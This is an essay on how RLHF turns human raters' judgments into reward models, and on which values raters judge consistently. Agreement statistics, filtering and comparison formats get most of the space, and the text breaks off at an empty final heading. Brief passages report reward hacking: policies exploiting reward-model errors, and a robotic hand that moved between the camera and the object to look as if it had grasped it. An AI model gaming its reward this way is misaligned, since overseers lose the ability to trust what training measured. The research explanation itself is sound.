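# Why optimization favors values that raters can judge easily

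## How human judgments become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer, which is the case for much of what people ask a chatbot. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will pick, and developers then adjust the chatbot to produce more answers that the second model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time. Developers have since added other training signals.

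Training on human judgments may neglect qualities that people find hard to judge. People can easily see whether an answer is well organized, but it is much harder to tell whether it is honest about its own uncertainty, fair to the people it affects, or good for the user a year later. If training reinforces only what people notice, chatbots could become reliably tidy and pleasant but less reliably honest, fair, or good for users in the long term. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, raised a broader concern about easily measured goals in 2019. This account is plausible, but parts of it could be false, and finding out which parts requires following a single judgment through the whole procedure.

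### A question about savings

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to lend their brother most of their savings. The chatbot produces two answers. A rater, a person who compares or scores answers to produce training data, has to pick one.

Answer A has headings, a short list of pros and cons, and a firm recommendation to lend the money under a signed agreement. Its claim that loans between relatives have no tax consequences is false for some large interest-free loans in the United States. Answer B is three plain paragraphs with correct tax information. It includes a caveat that nobody can tell from one message how likely the brother is to repay, and a question about what the user would do if the money never came back.

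The answers differ on four criteria, or qualities that a rater can judge. Answer A has the better layout, but answer B is more accurate, more honest about uncertainty and probably more useful to someone who is still deciding.

### From a choice to a score

The procedure took its familiar form in InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors first wrote good answers, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Then the contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. These pairs are called preference data, and the InstructGPT set covered about 33,000 prompts.

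The records contain less information than the judgments behind them. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, so two wrong answers still make a usable pair. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Raters for Anthropic's early Claude models marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the training of the reward model kept only which side they had favored. The reason for the preference is usually lost as well, so a rater who picks A for its headings and a rater who picks A because they believe its tax advice leave identical records.

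People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and favored the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Any model of such choices has to deal in probabilities. The usual one is the formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

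P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in *Lecture 2* of an accompanying course.

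The scores come from a reward model, typically a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number. For each recorded pair, the training program uses the scores to compute the probability of the rater's choice, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the error. The error is 0.11 if the predicted probability was 90%, and 2.3 if it was 10%. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. Where raters split on pairs of a certain kind, these adjustments pull in opposite directions, and the score difference settles roughly where the predicted share of choices matches the observed share.

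Reward models predict raters' choices about as well as disagreement among the raters allows. The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of raters whose data they had not seen, while training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

But a single number has to combine everything that affects a rater's choice. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the design of the screen they used. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the underlying assumptions, such as that any preference can be measured and that a higher score means better behavior, through economics and control engineering. An engineer minimizing a machine's energy use has a clear definition of success, but nobody has one for advice about a brother.

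### From a score to a different model

In the last stage, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them without human review, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's last stage used 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so an error in the reward model could pass directly into the policy.

For this reason developers have usually held the policy back. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already included a penalty for moving far from the starting model. With the penalty, training maximizes the average of

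r(answer) − β × log(P_new(answer) / P_start(answer))

where P_start is the probability that the starting model would produce the answer, P_new is the same probability for the policy, and β sets the price of drifting. A policy that maximizes the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give the penalty two purposes: it deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model was competent to begin with.

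Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows that the best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the reward model scores Answer A one point above Answer B, training with β at 1 multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by 2.7. With β at 0.2, it multiplies them by 148, based on the same evidence from raters. Stiennon and colleagues tried a range of penalties on a model that summarized Reddit posts. Raters judged the summaries better after light optimization, but quality fell under heavier optimization, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

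Current training draws on more kinds of judgment than this. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes combining fixed rules, trained reward models and language models that write evaluations. The combination serves three broad aims, one of which the developers call "emotional intelligence." For mathematics, science and code, automated judges mark each result right or wrong, and the developers removed the penalty for these tasks to speed up learning. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models do the same, since a policy has much less room to exploit a checkable reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also separates tasks with checkable results from the rest. For research reports, it describes using a language model instead of a human rater to check each report against a rubric, a written list of items to satisfy. Companies also sometimes show ordinary users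 two answers and record which one they pick. Raters therefore include ordinary users as well as paid annotators, and often the rater is not a person, but in each case it matters what the rater can see in an answer.

### What five minutes can reveal

Raters spend little time on each judgment. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), simply choosing between two long answers to deliberately difficult queries took about seven minutes. *JudgmentBench* (2026) allowed expert lawyers up to 20 minutes to evaluate each piece of legal work, but the recorded hours average roughly five minutes per evaluation. Five minutes seems a fair allowance for the savings question.

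A rater can judge layout in a few seconds. There is also time to check the tax claim in Answer A, but only a rater who thinks to doubt it will do so, and the firm tone gives no reason to. The rater can see that Answer B expresses uncertainty, because it says it cannot predict repayment. To judge whether that is the right amount of doubt, the rater would have to know how often such loans go unpaid, and an answer that hedged every sentence would look just as modest. The rater can see that an answer might leave somebody better able to decide, but not whether it helps this user, because the rater sees only the text and not the user, the brother or what happens over the following year.

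A value can be hard to judge for different reasons. Sometimes the rater has the evidence but finds it hard to assess, and the tax claim is a mild example. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Expertise and better tools can help with this, up to a point.

Sometimes raters cannot judge a quality because what they are shown does not contain the evidence they need. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. Ouyang and colleagues had the same problem with text. They had asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful," but dropped the question because it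 required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions about what the text contained, such as violent content or the denigration of a protected class. This was a sensible change, but it replaced a quality that raters could not see in the text, however carefully they reread it, with several that they could.

Raters can also disagree about what is good even when they have all the relevant information. One rater thinks that family comes first and finds B's question about losing the money cold, while another thinks that an adviser's job is to protect the savings. Neither is mistaken, and more time with the responses would not make them agree. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three well-known projects and object that current methods treat such differences as noise, so the majority's preference prevails. However,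 the rates do not show how much of the disagreement comes from values and how much from carelessness, and the two need different remedies.

### Three links

The claim that training favors easily judged values is a chain of three claims:

1. Raters judge some criteria more consistently than others.
2. The reward model gives the consistently judged criteria larger learned weights. (A learned weight is how much the score rises when a criterion improves by one unit.)
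3. Optimization changes the policy most on the criteria with the largest weights.

A reward model may give more weight to qualities that raters judge consistently. If raters compare 100 pairs of answers that differ only in layout and choose the neater answer 90 times, the Bradley-Terry formula fits a score difference of log(90/10), or about 2.2. If they compare another 100 pairs that differ only in how well the stated uncertainty fits the facts, and choose the better answer 55 times, the difference is log(55/45), or about 0.2. Layout then gets about eleven times the weight, even if every rater would say that honesty matters more. These weights are a simplification, because real reward models are neural networks and real answers differ in many ways at once, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

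Casper and colleagues give a starker example. Evaluators always recognize one type of action as worth 1. In 40% of cases they recognize a second type as worth 10, and in the other 60% they overlook its value and rate it zero. The second type is worth at least four times as much as the first on average, but it loses six out of ten comparisons with it.

How consistently people judge a criterion depends partly on how a developer prepares them. An earlier project on summaries found that its raters were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions. These raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Such preparation may make a hard criterion fairly easy to judge.

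A criterion that raters judge consistently does not necessarily gain much weight in the reward model. Raters could agree perfectly on which of two answers contains more commas, but the reward model would learn almost nothing from that agreement because raters don't choose answers on that basis. A criterion that raters cannot see may still gain weight through one they can see, if the two tend to occur together.

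A large weight in the reward model does not always lead to a large change in the policy. If the policy already lays out every answer neatly, its layout has little room to improve, however much the reward model favors it. A strong penalty can keep all the changes small, and a separate automatic fact check can improve accuracy when the raters' choices do not. So a finding that raters disagree about fairness, for example, does not show whether training neglects it.

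## Which qualities raters agree on

Raters agree more about some criteria than about others, but it is hard to say which. Depending on the study, mental health clinicians either agree almost unanimously on whether a chatbot's answers are safe or hardly agree at all. Some of this conflict comes from differences in the raters and the answers they read. A good deal of it comes from how agreement is calculated, because one common measure can show high agreement and another low agreement for the same ratings.

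### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which raters give the same judgment. It is easy to understand, but it can overstate how well raters agree. Suppose two raters read the same 100 answers, and each calls 3 unsafe and the other 97 safe, but they choose different answers as unsafe. They differ on only 6 answers, so their percent agreement is 94%, even though there is no answer that both called unsafe. Finding unsafe answers was presumably the purpose of the ratings.

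Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same totals but assigned the labels at random. In the example, both raters would say "safe" 0.97 × 0.97 of the time and "unsafe" 0.03 × 0.03 of the time, so p_e is 0.9418. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these two raters did slightly worse than chance. If each rater had called half of the answers unsafe and they had still agreed on 94, kappa would have been 0.88.

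Researchers often measure agreement on scaled scores with a weighted kappa, which gives more weight to larger gaps between raters' scores. With quadratic weights, a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) also suits scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / total variance

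The rest comes from some raters being stricter than others and from other unpredictable variation in their scores. Averaging across raters makes scores more reliable. If a single rater's scores have an ICC of 0.27, the average of three raters' scores has an ICC of about 0.53.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores. Klaus Krippendorff advised against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67. A fixed difference in strictness between raters alone can make alpha negative. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is about −1, even though both rank every pair of answers the same way.

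A weakness of kappa, the ICC and alpha is that they fall when the answers barely differ. If nearly every answer deserves the same score, most of the variation in scores comes from raters' small errors.

### HelpSteer2's five criteria

For *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues had about 1,000 raters in the United States score answers from 0 to 4 on five criteria, with at least three raters for each answer. They measured agreement with a quadratic-weighted kappa at first, again after they had clarified the guidelines and checked the raters' work, and again after a final round of filtering.

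| Criterion | Kappa, first collection | Kappa, after improvements | Kappa, final | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |

The raters agreed far better on correctness than on verbosity or coherence. This doesn't fit the easy-to-judge account, since anyone can see how long an answer is or whether it is coherent, while checking its facts takes knowledge and effort.

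The last column explains much of the puzzle. The answers came mostly from capable models, and their average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4. Nearly all of them were coherent, so the scores had little room to vary. When raters use a scale in similar ways, the weighted kappa is roughly

κ ≈ 1 − (average squared gap between two raters) / (2 × variance of the scores)

The published figures suggest that two raters typically differed by about 0.7 points on coherence and 0.8 points on helpfulness. These estimates are rough because the published spreads may describe scores averaged over several raters, and adjusting for that puts both gaps near 0.9. Either way, the raters' scores were about as close on coherence as on helpfulness. Coherence has roughly half the kappa of helpfulness because so few answers were incoherent, and a set with more incoherent answers might well have produced a high kappa.

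Unclear instructions also contributed to disagreement. For example, raters did not know whether to judge coherence against the earlier turns of a conversation. Kappa for coherence more than doubled while the researchers and their vendor settled such questions and removed unreliable raters. The final filter then dropped answers whose helpfulness scores were far apart, so part of the resulting rise in kappa for helpfulness was automatic.

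The high figure for correctness also needs caution. Correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.94, so raters may have been recording much the same overall verdict twice. Raters can also agree and be wrong. Two raters who both believe the false tax claim in Answer A, the confident reply to the savings question, will agree that the answer is correct. Their judgments are reliable, because they are consistent, but not valid, because they don't measure what the criterion is supposed to capture.

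Stronger agreement on a criterion did not mean it had more influence on the overall judgment. Raters agreed somewhat more on verbosity than on coherence, but verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, compared with 0.50 for coherence.

Agreement figures also depend heavily on which judgments researchers discard. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for overall preferences between two answers. They calculated it after keeping the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropping the pairs on which even those three were far apart. Such a figure describes the data a reward model is trained on, but it overstates how well people agree when they first read the answers.

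### Three psychiatrists

None of HelpSteer2's criteria concerns ethics or a user's welfare. Mental health support involves both, and in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts could agree when rating AI responses in this area. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying the severity of the user's condition and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each replied to every message, producing 360 answers. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales and comparing practice ratings. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written it.

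They agreed poorly on all eight. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and the single-rater figures ran from 0.087 to 0.295:

| Criterion | ICC |
|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 |
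| Active listening | 0.295 |

The psychiatrists agreed as much on correctness, the most factual criterion, as on empathy. They agreed most on active listening, which sounds like a soft quality, perhaps because they could check the text to see whether the answer reflected and paraphrased what the user had said.

Disagreement also varied with the subject. Jafari and colleagues highlight answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, where the psychiatrists' scores lay an average of 0.60 points from their mean, and answers that risked supporting self-harm, where the figure was 0.57. It was also 0.60 for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The figure was lowest, at 0.46, for answers that risked punishing behavior related to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The difference between the figures for suicidal thoughts and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder is statistically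 significant but small, about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

Boundaries had the lowest ICC of any criterion and an alpha of −0.203. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews after the scoring, C said that an answer earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Anyone could check an answer against either standard in seconds, so a rubric that specified one of them would probably have raised agreement a great deal.

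Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. But a fixed difference in strictness can also produce a negative alpha, and C's near-constant 2s fit that explanation better. The distinction matters for RLHF because strictness cancels out when a rater chooses between two answers. A rater who gives almost everything a 2 will rarely prefer one answer to another on that criterion. So the psychiatrists would probably have agreed more about which of two answers was better than their separate scores suggest, though nobody asked them to choose.

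The interviews also showed broader differences between the raters. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure if it drove the user away. Rater B also doubted that the scoring had a right answer, saying "There's no blood test for a good response." Rater C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another.

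Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled and that more training would not have removed it. Their case is convincing for boundaries but weaker for the other criteria, because each psychiatrist scored each answer only once and nobody knows how many scores would have changed a week later. The interviews don't resolve this, because people sometimes give fluent reasons for choices they never made, an effect known as choice blindness. With only three raters, we also cannot tell whether a rater's scores reflect a clinical philosophy or a personal habit.

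### Clinicians who seemed to agree

Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) report very different results in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*. Three clinicians rated 267 AI-written answers to people seeking mental health support, and all three agreed on safety 98.84% of the time. They agreed on empathy 95.37% of the time and on guidance, their least consistent criterion, 91.57%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that experts can reliably assess risk.

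These figures are percent agreement, not corrected for chance. The researchers first reduced the five-point scale to two categories, inadequate (1 or 2) and adequate (3 to 5). An AI system had already revised the answers to improve them, and the revised answers averaged 4.98 out of 5 for safety, so at most two could have scored 2 or lower. The answers were even more uniformly safe than in the example of the 97 safe answers, and three clinicians who marked every answer adequate without reading it would have agreed 100% of the time.

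Rahman and colleagues also report that at least two of the three clinicians agreed in every case, but this is guaranteed when three people choose between two categories. Guidance had both the lowest average score and the lowest agreement, so the clinicians probably had more borderline cases to disagree about. The clinicians saw hardly any unsafe answers, so the result is good news about the revised answers but does not show that clinicians can tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

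Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, found yet another order of agreement. Three medical experts scored 59 of the chatbot's answers to questions from pregnant women in India, on a scale of 1 to 3. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.45 for correctness, 0.37 for how well the answer suited the local context, and 0.14 for communication quality, meaning readability, flow and tone. By another measure, the gap between correctness and communication was much smaller: 78% of correctness scores and 72% of communication scores were within half a point of the other experts' average.

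Jha and colleagues attribute the low figure to the subjectivity of tone, clarity and alarmism. Subjectivity is probably part of the reason, since the experts' scores also differed more on average for communication (0.41 points) than for correctness (0.27). But each pair of experts had only 18 to 39 answers in common, and the kappas for correctness ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 across pairs.

The three groups of clinicians contradict each other less than they seem to. Raters with much the same ability to recognize a dangerous answer could produce both the psychiatrists' low ICCs for harm and the near-unanimity on safety. Paraphrasing what a user said and striking the right tone are also different things to look for, though both sound like communication. A fair test of agreement on safety would need plenty of unsafe answers and a measure that corrects for chance.

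### Ratings without a preference behind them

All of these figures compare one rater with another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask a more basic question: whether a rating reflects any preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion and were just being cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types, which they illustrate with people who scored the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale:

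- A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no preference but has to enter something. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem either balanced or evasive.
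- A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the task, such as careless reading. A chatbot that merely repeated the user's message got 47 from someone who later gave it 1.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes. Typically it stays much the same over time and across different wordings of the question.

In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, the researchers found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent ratings. They also depend on how the researchers judged content, because they count an inconsistency as a non-attitude when the exchange, such as a greeting, gives nobody a reason to prefer anything. So their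 finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes is nearly true by definition.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI are, from 0 to 100. It includes three pairs of requests that mean the same thing in different words. In 71% of cases, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

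When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the requests. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average, so their errors did not cancel out as purely random errors tend to. Adding more raters of the same kind would not remove this bias.

The new verdicts are not necessarily better. A rater who gives every request a 100 is perfectly consistent, and a habit of scoring high leaves less room for inconsistency, so part of the pattern may be an effect of the scale. The filter may also exclude people who sincerely hold more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

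Consistency checks can also miss differences in how raters interpret a quality, as the researchers acknowledge. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be entirely consistent while measuring different things. The strictest psychiatrist might well have passed any repeatability test on boundaries.

### Seeing two answers side by side

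Most preference data come from people who see two answers together. A series of experiments in the 1990s suggests that seeing options together changes which qualities affect people's judgments. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, offers tended to be higher for the smaller dictionary, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

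Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everybody knows that a torn cover is bad. Somebody who sees only one dictionary has to rely on the cover. People who see both can compare the number of entries and take it into account. In general, an attribute that is hard to judge on its own has more influence when people see the options side by side.

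A second experiment tested this prediction with two candidates for a programming job. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the required language, and the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70 programs. Students said they understood the grades much better than the program counts. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates offered an average salary of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. When each student saw only one candidate, the average offers were $26,800 for the experienced candidate and $32,700 for the one with better grades. Hsee (1998) found the same kind of reversal with dinnerware: when each person saw only one set, people valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with 31 intact pieces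 and a few broken ones.

This is partly encouraging for RLHF. If people neglect qualities that are hard to judge when they see only one answer, asking them to compare two answers should restore some of those qualities' influence. A rater who reads only Answer A may not notice that it never mentions the risk of losing the money. The omission is easier to see when the rater compares it with Answer B.

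But the experiments met two conditions that made judgment easy. They always showed participants the important attribute, as a number of entries or programs, and participants knew which direction was better, an assumption that Hsee and colleagues state explicitly. Long-term welfare doesn't meet the first condition, because neither answer contains the evidence. Honesty about uncertainty often doesn't meet the second, because more doubt is not always better. A comparison helps when the rater has no standard to judge by, but it can't supply missing evidence or settle a dispute about values.

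Side-by-side comparison can also give more influence to the wrong qualities. Few people could say whether 400 words is long for an answer about family loans, but anyone can see that it is longer than 250. Length is therefore likely to influence raters more when they compare answers side by side, and a rater who assumes that longer means more thorough will reward it.

Raters may even give fairness less weight when they compare options side by side. In an experiment that Hsee and colleagues review, participants imagined a dispute with a neighbor and considered two settlements. One gave them $600 and the neighbor $800, and the other gave each $500. Side by side, 75% found the first more acceptable. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. People could judge whether a split was equal without comparing it to another, but seeing both settlements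 drew their attention to the extra $100. Sunstein (2018) points out in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that findings like these do not settle whether either way of judging is reliable.

Comparing answers does not seem to make raters agree more, either. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge the same 720 pairs of answers both by scoring each answer and by choosing between the two. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the choices. However, the students disagreed about different items in the two formats. The size of two students' disagreement over an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with its size in the other. Much of what makes an item hard to judge therefore seems to come from the question raters must answer about it.

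### Factual and moral criteria

Raters don't always agree more about facts than about values, so developers can't rely on that distinction to predict which qualities training will neglect. Correctness has the highest agreement in HelpSteer2 and in the maternal health study, but the psychiatrists agreed no more about correctness than about empathy. People can also judge some questions of value at a glance, such as whether an equal split is fair.

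In an experiment reported in *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023), pairs of researchers scored chatbot replies on appropriateness, the amount of information, and how human the reply seemed. All of them started from the same one-sentence definitions. Two of the pairs scored the same replies repeatedly, discussing their differences between rounds, until their average kappa passed 0.7. Partners ended up agreeing with each other more than with members of the other pair, and each pair had developed its own rules for difficult cases. The two pairs, which had never spoken to each other, agreed best on appropriateness, even though that is a judgment about social norms and the amount of information in a reply seems almost countable.

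The evidence partly supports the first link. Agreement varies by criterion, sometimes by a factor of two or more within a single study. But the same criterion can rank high in agreement with one set of answers and instructions and low with another, and whether it is factual or moral is a poor predictor of its rank. A developer who wants to know whether raters can judge honesty or fairness consistently has to measure their agreement on the answers and with the instructions that will produce the training data.

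## How data selection leaves some values out

Only some of people's judgments reach a reward model. Developers choose which raters to hire, which questions and answers to show them, and which of their judgments to keep. A value can lose influence at any of these points, even if raters can judge it easily.

### Keeping the judgments that agree

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues brought in two more raters whenever the first three raters' helpfulness scores for an answer differed by more than two points. They kept only the three sets of scores that agreed most closely. Their vendor also removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. A final filter removed the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. In total, they and the vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

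Similar filtering raised agreement among the raters of a companion dataset. They compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw judgments, 0.843 after filtering, and 0.878 after the researchers also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero.

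Suppose four raters apply this scale to the savings question. Three of them like the layout of Answer A and enter −1, −1 and −2. The fourth checks the tax claim, finds that it is false, and enters 3 for Answer B. The average of all four scores is −0.25, which rounds to zero and would exclude the pair from training. But the filter discards the 3 as an outlier, just as it would if the rater had clicked the wrong button. The other three scores average −1.33, so the pair goes into training as a slight preference for Answer A.

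Many outliers are mistakes, though, and there is a good case for removing them. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's 10,000 or so pairs picked the better answer 88.8% of the time on RewardBench, a widely used test. The same base model scored 73.9% after training on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with more than 160,000 comparisons. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that Anthropic had largely let its raters follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmless. The HelpSteer2 model was also more accurate on safety, even though its dataset did not focus on it. Filtering can't explain the whole difference, because HelpSteer2 also had answers from stronger models.

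In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found further evidence that careful selection helps. They checked five public preference datasets with an independent reward model, which agreed with only 70–80% of the recorded choices in four of them. They then built a mixture without the noisy or redundant pairs. It was 30% smaller than the best single dataset but produced better results on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks test abilities such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, so they would not reveal a loss of fairness or of concern for users' welfare.

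A filter can improve the labels for a value while leaving fewer of them. Suppose three raters judge each pair independently, with the same chances of picking the better answer as in the earlier example (90% for layout and 55% for uncertainty), and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs. From 100 pairs of each kind, the filter keeps about 73 for layout but only 26 for uncertainty. About 65% of the remaining uncertainty labels favor the better answer, up from 55%, but the reward model now trains on nearly three times as many layout pairs as uncertainty pairs.

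Filtering by agreement does a different kind of harm when raters disagree about values. Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should reduce annotation errors but preserve legitimate variation in what people think is good. An agreement filter removes both, and it amplifies majority opinions when it removes dissent. Wang and colleagues set HelpSteer2's two-point threshold partly because some differences reflect personal preference. For the later HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with wide disagreement because the task might be "overly subjective" or raters might have missed something important.

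*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence on how much disagreement about values such filters remove. It classified the reasons for disagreement in a sample from the unfiltered HelpSteer2 judgments and another from MultiPref, also a preference dataset. A single disagreement could have several causes.

| Source of disagreement | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
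| Length and detail | 44% | 38% |
| Format | 32% | 20% |
| Errors in an answer | 24% | 14% |
| Unclear request | 22% | 20% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 0% | 16% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect raters' preferences rather than mistakes. In HelpSteer2, those preferences were mostly about style, so filtering out these disputes probably did little to suppress moral views. It may even have helped correctness by removing pairs on which raters disagreed about length, which is the opposite of what the easy-to-judge account would predict. The same filter would have removed more disagreement about values in MultiPref, which contained more disputes about safety.

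Keeping dissenting judgments in the data would not be enough to preserve their influence. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on every individual judgment, and these models still scored disputed pairs about as decisively as pairs that raters agreed on.

### Choosing raters and telling them what matters

Selection can begin before anyone rates the training examples. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, researchers commonly screen raters for agreement with one another and with experts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues checked how often candidates agreed with them when ranking answers and when flagging sensitive texts, with a soft cutoff of 75% for each. They also had candidates write answers to sensitive prompts, and asked them which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

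This kind of screening selects raters who share the researchers' priorities, which are not necessarily superficial. Three of the four InstructGPT criteria concerned sensitive content, so the screening may well have selected raters who paid more attention to harm than an average group would. Researchers who check facts carefully would tend to select raters who do the same. But a rater who notices something the researchers overlook may look unreliable to them.

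Instructions to raters can change the balance more directly. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Truthfulness therefore had a lower priority in training because of the researchers' instructions, regardless of how well raters could judge it.

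### When both answers express the same values

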